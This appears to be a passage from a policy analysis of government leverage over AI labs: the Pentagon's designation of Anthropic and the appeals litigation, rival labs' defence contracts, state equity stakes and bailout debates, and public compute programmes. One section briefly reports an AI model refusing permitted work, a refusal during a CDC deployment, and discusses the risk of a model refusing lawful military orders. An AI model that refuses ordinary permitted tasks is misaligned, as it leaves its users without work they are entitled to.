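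Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

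The majority had good reason to care about effects, because a model that refuses a lawful order in combat could get people killed whatever its maker intended. But every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. The secretary would still have to find that the risk was significant and the exclusion necessary, though judges rarely second-guess such findings.

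The two courts also seem to have judged the danger differently. Judge Lin treated Claude Gov's usage policy as a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, while Katsas thought the company could enforce it through training. Both can be partly right, because Anthropic can't intervene once the Pentagon is running a model, but training may already have made the model unwilling to do certain tasks. In the one refusal Judge Lin discussed in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing before deployment should catch many such refusals, though it can't reproduce every situation in a war.

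The evidence on the Pentagon's motive is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, because he offered to drop his threat if Anthropic signed. Michael's memorandum also put the contract terms first in its account of how the risk had grown. But wanting different terms doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he and the president attacked the company's ideology. The Pentagon probably wanted to get the clause and to make an example of a critic.

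Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court. It said the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

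### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

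The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract is weaker than Anthropic's. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could approve a weapon that Anthropic's terms would have ruled out.

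The gap on surveillance narrowed in early March, when OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract after criticism that the first version merely repeated existing law. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, a practice that can be legal. It also requires a separate agreement before intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) can use the service. The word "intentional" still leaves room for information about Americans collected by accident, which had been one of Anthropic's worries.

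Google signed a classified agreement in April allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. Under the agreement, The Information reported, the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If so, Google's limits are closer to a shared statement of intent than to a restriction it could enforce. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard before Anthropic's deadline.

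These agreements make it harder to say what the dispute was about. The Pentagon accepted some written limits from OpenAI days after telling Anthropic that it needed unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. One explanation is that OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to existing law and policy, which leaves the final decision with the government. Another is that the Pentagon preferred OpenAI for reasons unrelated to the contract wording, as Amodei claimed in a leaked internal memo. The differences in wording make the first explanation plausible but don't rule out the second.

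### What each side gained and lost

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted from Anthropic through ordinary negotiation, before making any threats. The threats and bans did not get Anthropic to concede the last two points. They may have influenced other labs, which saw that the Pentagon carries out its threats. But xAI had already agreed, and OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to take a rival's place, so the size of this effect is unknown.

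By early May, the Pentagon had also announced agreements for its classified networks with several more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. In the bargaining model described earlier, these agreements gave the government a better fallback in future talks with any single lab.

In return, the Pentagon gave up a product its own secretary had praised, and its contractors had to remove Claude from tools they had already built. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members had lost contracts and were reworking their products. The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, Anthropic offered agencies access to Mythos, a new model for finding and fixing software security flaws. NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it that month, according to news reports Judge Lin cited.

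Anthropic's actual losses are hard to separate from its forecasts. It told Judge Lin that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the value of its Pentagon agreement, which could have paid at most $100 million a year. The designation therefore threatened Anthropic mainly through lost sales to other companies.

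Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That figure is the company's own, and a larger loss helps its case in court. The losses it documented were smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model for work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with questions or doubts.

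Meanwhile, the company's annualized revenue grew from about $14 billion in February to $81 billion at the end of October. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February, two weeks before the bans. At the November listing price, Amazon's and Google's stakes imply a value for the company of about $1.1 trillion.

The government told Judge Lin that such growth disproved the harm. She gave the argument little weight because her injunction had been in force for most of the period. But the narrower ban, the section 4713 designation, remained in effect from March, and investors bought the shares two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld it. The wider ban lasted only a month, so the growth doesn't show that Anthropic would have prospered if every defence contractor had stopped dealing with it.

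### Refusing to buy and shutting a company out

The Pentagon's main principle is that officials who answer to an elected president should make military decisions. This is sound, and Amodei said publicly that he agreed. A usage limit on one company's product normally leaves those decisions with officials, because the Pentagon can use another product for the forbidden task. But if a department has built its classified work around a single model, replacing it takes months, and until then a limit on that model can work like a veto. This worry had some basis in February because of Anthropic's early lead on classified networks, but it has less now that the Pentagon has several suppliers.

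The Pentagon could have avoided much of the problem by settling the limits before it came to rely on Claude. Instead, it accepted them for two years and then demanded a change. This resembles the hold-up described earlier, because by then Anthropic had gone through a long security review and built a special version of its model for government use. Companies that expect such demands will charge more, invest less in government products or keep their objections quiet.

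Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, in which case Anthropic would lose only the Pentagon's money. A ban on Claude in contractors' work for the Pentagon goes further, but it has a reasonable purpose, because software inside a subcontractor's product still ends up in the Pentagon's systems. The government argued that ending its own contracts would not have solved this problem. Judge Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem, and that ordinary procurement rules already seem to cover risky subcontractors.

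The Pentagon could also have banned particular models in each contract. That would have kept Claude out of its systems without officially calling Anthropic a danger to the country, a label that can frighten customers outside defence. A ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic does nothing to protect military systems. It served only to make refusing the Pentagon's terms more expensive, and the government's lawyers did not defend it in court.

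If the September ruling stands, a lab that rejects a clause the Pentagon wants will risk losing its sales to defence contractors as well as the contract. A smaller lab that sold mainly to defence contractors would have a much worse fallback than Anthropic had, so the Pentagon could probably get it to accept the same clause just by threatening those sales.

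## Equity stakes, loan guarantees and rescue

As a customer, the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to accept the clause it wanted. A government can also seek influence over a lab by owning part of it or guaranteeing its debts. Since 2025 the United States has taken shares in dozens of companies, including the chipmaker Intel, but not in a frontier lab.

### What each instrument gives the state

An ordinary share gives its holder part of the profits and usually a vote. A golden share carries a veto or other powers out of proportion to its size. A warrant is the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An expected rescue is a belief among lenders and managers that the state would pay, without the contract that a loan guarantee involves.

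| Instrument | What the state can decide | What it can learn | What it can earn | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Little, unless the stake is large | What other shareholders learn, or more if the contract says so | Dividends and any rise in the price | What it paid |
| Golden share | The matters named in the agreement | Plans that need its consent | Usually nothing | No money, but it takes the blame for bad vetoes |
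| Warrant | Nothing until it buys the shares | Nothing by right | Any rise above the fixed price | What it gave for the warrant |
| Loan guarantee | The conditions of the loan, before it signs | The borrower's accounts, if the contract requires them | A fee | Up to the whole guaranteed debt |
| Expected rescue | Nothing before a crisis, a great deal during one | Nothing before a crisis | Nothing, unless it takes shares when it pays | A sum that nobody has fixed in advance |

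A guarantor has most of its leverage before it signs. Suppose a lab wants to borrow $10 billion for a data centre, and lenders would charge 10% interest without a guarantee and 5% with one. The guarantee would save the lab $500 million a year, so the state can ask for a lot in return. If the lab has a 15% chance of defaulting and the lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the state's expected loss is $900 million.

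After signing a loan guarantee, the state would bear part of the cost of its own sanctions against the lab. An export ban that raised the chance of default to 40% would increase the state's expected loss by $1.5 billion, to $2.4 billion. A guarantee therefore makes the state's threats against the lab less believable.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, are the classic case of an expected rescue. Their bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them, but investors lent to the companies at low interest rates because they expected the government to rescue them. The government took over both companies in 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion. It had carried the risk for decades without charging for it. Once the companies were failing, it could dictate terms, and it took warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock.

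### Intel

In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10% of the company, as CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* recounts. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel, mainly grants for chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022.

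Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the Commerce Department would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, at an average price of $20.47. It received 274.6 million at closing. The other 158.7 million are in escrow and go to the department as the government makes payments under Secure Enclave, a programme to produce chips for the military. If the government never makes some of those payments, for whatever reason, the department still receives half of the remaining shares at no charge.

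The government's Intel shares give it almost no control, an arrangement that LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls "capital without control". The government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except on matters that would damage Intel's relationship with the government or its duties under the agreement. It has no board seat and no right to information beyond what other shareholders get (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*). On most questions, the stake therefore strengthens Intel's management against its other shareholders.

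The warrants may influence Intel more than the votes do. They let the department buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, the foundry, falls below 51%. The department's existing stake was worth about $41 billion in October 2026, or roughly $95 a share if that figure counts the shares in escrow. At that price, the department would make about $18 billion by exercising the warrants, at the expense of the other shareholders. Intel's board thus has a strong reason to keep majority ownership of the foundry, and that reason has grown stronger as the share price has risen.

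The government gave up most of the conditions on its grants in exchange for the shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the conditions the department removed, including construction milestones, workforce requirements and its right to a share of the cash from unusually profitable projects. Intel still cannot spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and limits on its expansion in certain foreign countries remain. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* argues that dropping the other conditions seems contrary to the spirit of a law meant to get factories built. But Intel was in trouble and might have missed its milestones anyway.

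Intel's board thought it had little choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board materials that a court unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. According to these materials, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief, who was also advised that "rejection will have consequences", against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The full notes of the meeting remain sealed, so this is one side's summary. If it is accurate, the government used the unpaid grants and the president's other powers as leverage to obtain the shares.

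The government's stake peaked at $61 billion before a sell-off reduced it to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Even the lower figure is about $32 billion more than the government agreed to pay. To realize this paper gain, the government would have to sell shares, and the agreement allows sales only through broad public offerings.

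### U.S. Steel

The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel without paying anything. Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy the company, and the president could block the purchase on national-security grounds. In June 2025 he allowed it after the two companies agreed to give the government a permanent say over decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad, cutting promised investment or relocating jobs.

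Within months, the administration used this power to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois (Lincicome 2026, *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*). The company must pay to keep the plant open. The golden share carries no direct financial stake, according to the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist*. The government thus has more say at U.S. Steel, where it has nothing to sell at a profit, than at Intel, where its stake is worth $41 billion.

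A golden share in a frontier lab could let the government veto a move abroad, a sale to a foreign company or the release of a dangerous model. This is the kind of control right that Grossman, Hart and Moore analysed, and a lab would want something in return for granting it. U.S. Steel and its buyer agreed to a golden share because they needed the president's approval, so the closest equivalent would be a lab that needed permission for a merger or a foreign investment.

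### A portfolio without a manager

The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes these investments, counts government stakes in 41 companies. Mint counts 43 deals, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) values at around $30 billion. The totals differ partly because some of the deals are preliminary. In *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, Roytburg (2026) found in July that nine deals with quantum-computing companies were closer to outline terms than to final agreements.

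No agency publishes a full list of the government's holdings. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as spending and provide few ways to record returns, so no budget document shows the rise in Intel's shares. Roytburg contrasts this with the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress put under a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. Lincicome adds that most of the gain comes from Intel and the other investments have returned little.

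The Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which Congress created in 2018 to invest abroad, is the only agency with clear authority to own shares. According to *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder*, from the finance newsletter moeonmargin (2026), a later law raised the DFC's investment ceiling to $205 billion and let it make some domestic investments under the Defense Production Act. Other agencies rely on broad wording in grant and contract laws to justify owning shares. Lawfare notes that courts may never test this reading, because a company that formally consented is unlikely to sue.

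The government could next take a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier labs use. Trump has talked about doing so since November 2026, after he helped reinstate the company's chief executive. He had not raised the idea with Nvidia by early December, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Nvidia also has no comparable grants that the government could convert into shares.

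### Proposals for public shares in AI labs

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of its shares, and Bloomberg had reported earlier that the company first raised the idea more than a year before (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage. The plan might extend to other labs and may need an act of Congress.

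In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Days later, when asked which companies he had in mind for a government stake, Trump answered, "All of them. All the big ones" (*Trump eyes a government stake in AI companies*, 2026). He said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on certain economic issues. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that returns from such stakes might pay for a dividend to American households.

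In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs but was vaguer than before about buying shares in them, saying, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in the company.

On 18 October, Anthropic announced its own plan to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns, subject to shareholder approval. The board could add another 2% for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline it had yet to announce (The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026)). At the November listing price, 5% was worth about $55 billion. The fund may give money to charities or directly to groups of people, but the government gets no shares, votes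 or income from it. Elon Musk responded by promising every child in America one SpaceX share, a gift worth about $10.7 billion in total at the time. This would not give the government anything either.

### What 5% of OpenAI could block

A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and $62.5 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion. The larger sum equals about 19 years of federal spending on non-defence AI research at the 2025 rate. Divided among all Americans, it would provide a one-time payment of roughly $180 each, but only if the government could sell the shares without depressing the price.

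A 5% stake in OpenAI, held as ordinary shares, would give the government almost no power to block decisions. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes all the directors, so the government could not elect any. A merger normally needs approval from a majority of voting shares, so 5% would matter only if the vote was close. The stake would not let the government stop OpenAI from releasing a model, refusing a military contract or ordering more chips.

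Some rights come with any reasonably large holding. While OpenAI is unlisted, an owner of 2% can sue the directors for ignoring its public purpose, and shareholders with a proper reason can inspect certain records. After a listing, $2 million of stock would be enough to sue, so the government wouldn't need $62.5 billion. For further powers, it would have to negotiate special rights, such as the one that let Microsoft delay OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

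A 50% stake in OpenAI would be worth $625 billion at the November valuation but would not guarantee control. At Anthropic, half of the Class A shares carry about a quarter of the general vote, and the founders would still outvote the state. To gain control, Congress would have to override the companies' charters as well as transfer the shares. Taking half of a company without payment would also invite a challenge under the Constitution's just compensation requirement, unless Congress could defend the transfer as a tax.

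### States that own shares but do not regulate

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia already have money in the labs through MGX and Humain. MGX has invested in OpenAI and took part in a $65 billion round at Anthropic. These governments can regulate what an American lab sells in their own countries, but they can't ban its product worldwide or order it to change a model. They can also offer land, electricity and more money, or refuse to invest again.

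Dario Amodei thought that even this gave them some power. In an internal memo that Wired published in July 2025, he told staff that accepting Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but that refusing it would make it harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. He also warned that investors gain soft power over a company that hopes for their money in later rounds. That influence has probably shrunk at Anthropic since its listing, and it is probably stronger at OpenAI, which is still looking for investors.

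Abu Dhabi also depends on Washington, because it needs American export licences for advanced chips. If an AI lab got into trouble, Abu Dhabi's money might only delay its collapse. An Abu Dhabi state fund put $7.5 billion into Citigroup in November 2007, and a year later the American government had to rescue the bank.

### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance the chips the company needed. A backstop is a public promise, explicit or expected, to cover losses or debts. She withdrew the remark within hours, saying the word had muddied her point. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one of the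 country's at least five frontier labs failed, others would take its place.

A letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House on 27 October complicated the denial. In it, OpenAI asked for a wider tax credit and for grants, loans or guarantees for manufacturers of data-centre and power-grid equipment. A guarantee for a factory that makes electrical transformers would not repay OpenAI's lenders, but it would make OpenAI's supplies cheaper. The government already gives this kind of indirect help. In November the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft had already agreed to buy.

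Sacks also said that month that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that the country "can't afford to go backwards". The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter, treats this as a sign that a rescue is coming. His two statements are compatible, since a government can let one lab fail and still support the industry. But a lender who believes the country can't afford a reversal has less reason to fear that the government will let a lab fail.

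### The rescue debate of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, lenders were worried about the AI industry's debts. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents computing to AI developers, owed about $50 billion, and insuring its debt against default cost about 13% of the sum insured per year, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. That price suggests that lenders were not counting on a rescue of CoreWeave, but it is weaker evidence of what they expected for OpenAI, whose failure would be far more visible.

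Progressive House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters drafted a resolution against bailouts. It would have Congress refuse extra money or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions close to collapse from AI losses, and instead help the Americans who are harmed (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). Horowitz, a conservative, reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks national security should not become a "blank check" for companies that borrowed too much. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) draw a political lesson from 2008, when voters came to believe that the Obama administration had saved bankers and left everyone else to fend for themselves.

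The case for a rescue depends on how far the losses would spread. Horowitz himself cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another, with roughly $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. If one large customer stopped paying, its suppliers and their lenders would lose money. Government agencies could lose services they use every day, and Chinese developers might gain customers.

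These are reasons to keep the services running and the banks solvent, but not to protect a lab's shareholders. Bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court reduces its debts and finds new owners, and the government could lend to it meanwhile on condition that those loans are repaid first. General Motors went through this process in 2009. The government forced out its chief executive, took about 61% of the reorganised company, and later sold the shares at a loss of more than $10 billion. The state has the most leverage when a company is about to fail, because the company's alternatives to a deal are very poor.

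But a promise not to rescue anyone is hard to believe. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and announced an $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG the next day. The House resolution would not bind a later Congress, and lenders know it. This is the soft budget constraint again, and the problem grows as a lab borrows more and as more agencies rely on its products. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) warns that turning a grant into shares can worsen the problem by tying taxpayers to a company that may later need more money.

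Some critics think the rescue has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They call a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November a covert bailout because it would speed up data-centre construction. This stretches the meaning of "bailout", since the bill contains no promise to pay anyone's debts. But they are right that favourable rules can support a struggling industry without appearing in a budget.

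### What is law and what is talk

| Measure | Latest known position, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intel shares | Done in August 2025, with some shares still in escrow |
| U.S. Steel golden share | In force, and the government has used it |
| Wider investment powers for the DFC | Law |
| Explicit authority for the Pentagon to own shares | Part of a defence bill still pending in August |
| 5% of OpenAI for the government | A reported offer, with no announced agreement |
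| 50% of large AI companies | Senator Sanders's proposal in Congress |
| Government stake in Nvidia | An idea of the president's |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | A company commitment that needed shareholder approval |
| Federal guarantee of a frontier lab's debts | None, and OpenAI says it does not want one |
| House resolution against AI bailouts | A draft, not introduced by late October |
| Permitting bill | Passed the Senate and went to the House in November |

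The midterm elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, and some Democrats have already asked for documents about the existing stakes. A law giving the president shares in the labs therefore looks unlikely unless it also satisfies the Democrats who want public ownership.

### Whether an owner can still regulate

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a personal stake in the teams. If the government owned part of OpenAI, any order that delayed a model would also lower the value of the public's shares. A 20% fall in OpenAI's November valuation would reduce the value of a 5% stake by $12.5 billion.

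That is less than 0.2% of a year's federal spending, so the budget alone gives officials little reason to go easy on the company. The government already has a larger interest in the labs' success through the 21% tax on corporate profits than a 5% stake would give it. But that tax applies to OpenAI's competitors too, while owning shares only in OpenAI would give officials a reason to favor it over Anthropic or Google. Owning 5% of every large lab would remove most of that bias, but the government would still have a reason to protect the whole industry from costly rules.

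Intel's experience suggests that the politics of a government stake matter more than its effect on the budget. Trump regularly takes credit for Intel's share price. Lincicome relays reports that Trump and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, pressed Apple to use Intel's factories when Apple's chief executive asked them for a tariff exemption, which Apple received. Nvidia and SpaceX also made deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. Lincicome is a committed opponent of state ownership, and the companies may have had commercial reasons too. But if the reports are right, the government used its power over trade to find customers for a company it partly owned. If it held a stake in an AI lab, the lab's competitors would have reason to fear that it would do the same for the lab.

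Governments also seem to enforce rules less strictly against what they own. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private power plants and water utilities in the United States and found that the public ones were more likely to break environmental and drinking-water rules and less likely to face penalties. The public facilities were wholly government-owned, so a 5% stake should have a weaker effect.

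Supporters of public ownership reply that it would give the government information about the labs and the public a claim on their profits. Owning shares doesn't automatically provide information, as the Intel case shows, and a law requiring labs to report to a regulator would provide better information without any shares. The argument about profits is more persuasive. If AI moves a large part of national income from wages to profits, taxes on wages will bring in less, and a public shareholding would recover some of the difference. The government could hold non-voting shares through a separate fund that has no contact with regulators. Norway has a similar arrangement for its oil company Equinor. The state owns about two-thirds of the shares, and a separate agency supervises offshore safety.

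A separate fund would not stop officials from fearing a lab's collapse, because that fear doesn't depend on owning shares. An official who believes a safety order could bankrupt a company with hundreds of billions in commitments will hesitate to sign it. Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to file plans for their orderly failure. A similar plan for a frontier lab would specify who would run its models for hospitals and agencies during a bankruptcy, and who would keep the weights secure. With such a plan, the government could refuse a rescue more credibly and enforce its rules with less fear of the consequences.

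## Public compute and state-backed AI developers

A government can invest in its own computers, data and research sites instead of buying shares in a lab. It can then threaten to withhold anything a lab needs that only the state can supply, and it loses less when talks with a lab fail if it can build or run AI models itself. In the earlier bargaining example, though, a working public alternative improved the ministry's result by only 7.5 out of 100.

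### What the American state can supply

Land and power are the simplest things for a government to offer. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, for private data centres and power plants. Large sites with good grid connections are scarce, so using a federal site can save a developer time. But labs can build on private land or rent computing from a cloud company, so withholding a federal site would delay a lab but not stop it.

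Classified knowledge is harder to replace, because no private company can sell it to a lab. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions in conversations with Claude. Anthropic could not have judged alone which questions were dangerous, because much of the relevant information is classified. However, a lab can earn billions from programmers and office workers without this knowledge, so withholding it would hurt the lab's safety work more than its income.

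The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, brings many of these resources together. The White House's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Energy Department to build a platform that links its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and federal scientific data. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined. Their contributions include the health and genetic records of the Million Veteran Program, more than 150 petabytes of NASA data, and NNSA test facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

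The $5 billion in that title is a total of federal commitments, and agencies are contributing data and facilities as well as research awards, so it is unclear how much of it is new money. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the programme, disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

The sums with a clear purpose are smaller. The U.S. Department of Energy announced more than $320 million of first investments in December 2025, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026 it offered research teams another $293 million, GovConWire reports. The White House then asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis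 work across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

The conditions on partners are mild. The executive order requires vetting of outside users, security rules and a policy on who owns the results, but it doesn't require labs to give up control of their models. Research teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. These terms are much the same as those under the Bayh-Dole Act. Large teams that applied for the $293 million also had to include a private partner, which gives companies some leverage over universities.

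OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed memorandums with the US Department of Energy in December 2025. Anything they produce for the department's Genesis Mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on one company's hardware design (insideHPC, *Genesis Mission*, 2025). This protects the government from relying on a single chipmaker, but it could still come to rely on a single lab's model. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as an agreement "to explore opportunities", which commits neither side to much.

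### Companies that contribute to a public programme

On 8 October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

The companies are contributing compute credits, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the White House has not said how long the companies have to deliver the credits, how agencies will share them or how their value was calculated. If a company counts its credits at list price, they cost it less than the announced figure. Amazon's cloud business said its $50 million would arrive over three years as credits on existing contracts, which works like a discount for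 a current customer.

Some of the pledges may also not be new. In July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from members of the Genesis consortium, including some direct funding. Adding October's $2.4 billion would give at least $3.2 billion, but in November FedScoop put the industry total at $2.5 billion. Some of July's money came from non-profits and philanthropies, which may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that October's figure included earlier pledges.

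The government presents the pledges as a way to do more science. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said they would help "channel billions of dollars across our science ecosystem". Gil was franker about the budget, telling FedScoop that partnerships were important because the programme was "limited by funding". David Appel of Amazon's cloud business, which sells computing power, rightly said that scientists "need computing power at scale".

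As with public money in the bargaining model, the pledges give a company leverage only if the other side could still lose them, so only credits that have not yet been delivered might give it leverage over the government. The industry pledges total more than five times the Senate's proposed ceiling, so Congress would not easily replace them. Nvidia accounts for about 40% of the total and Anthropic for 6%, so any leverage from the pledges would go more to the chipmakers than to the labs.

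A lab could gain more if researchers come to rely on the model its free credits give them access to. A team that has built its experiments around one model may have to pay the lab's full price when the credits run out. Having eleven suppliers limits this risk for the programme as a whole, but not for a particular team. The Energy Department could reduce the risk by requiring each funded team to test its work on a second model, though this would take extra time.

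Pledges may also earn companies goodwill. Anthropic's $150 million is less than 0.2% of its annualised revenue, a small price for better relations with 15 agencies. It made the pledge 13 days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon is also part of the Genesis Mission, and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, praised the programme in July. No public evidence shows that the pledge won Anthropic any concession, and the government was still opposing its request for a rehearing in November.

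### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has the more modest purpose of giving American academics computing power they could not otherwise afford. A federal task force proposed in 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The NSF instead started a pilot in January 2024, using existing federal machines and company donations. The pilot has supported several hundred projects. In 2025 the NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version.

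Donors played a large role in NAIRR from the beginning. Nvidia offered $30 million of computing and software and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits, while OpenAI offered up to $1 million of model access for research on safety and social effects. The programme helps academics study AI without working at a lab, which could give the government independent advice in a dispute, but it doesn't provide a product the government could use instead of Claude or ChatGPT.

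### France, Mistral and the gigafactories

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has invested in it since its first funding round but is one of many investors. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, supplied €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder. The French state is also an important customer. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the whole military access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. A French law or court order could apply directly to Mistral, but not to OpenAI.

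The French state has supported Mistral without gaining control of it. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company and owned shares in it. The final AI Act did include binding rules, with lighter ones for most openly released models. In February 2024, Mistral kept its new top model closed and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which sold the model through its cloud. This embarrassed supporters who had defended Mistral as an open European alternative to American companies.

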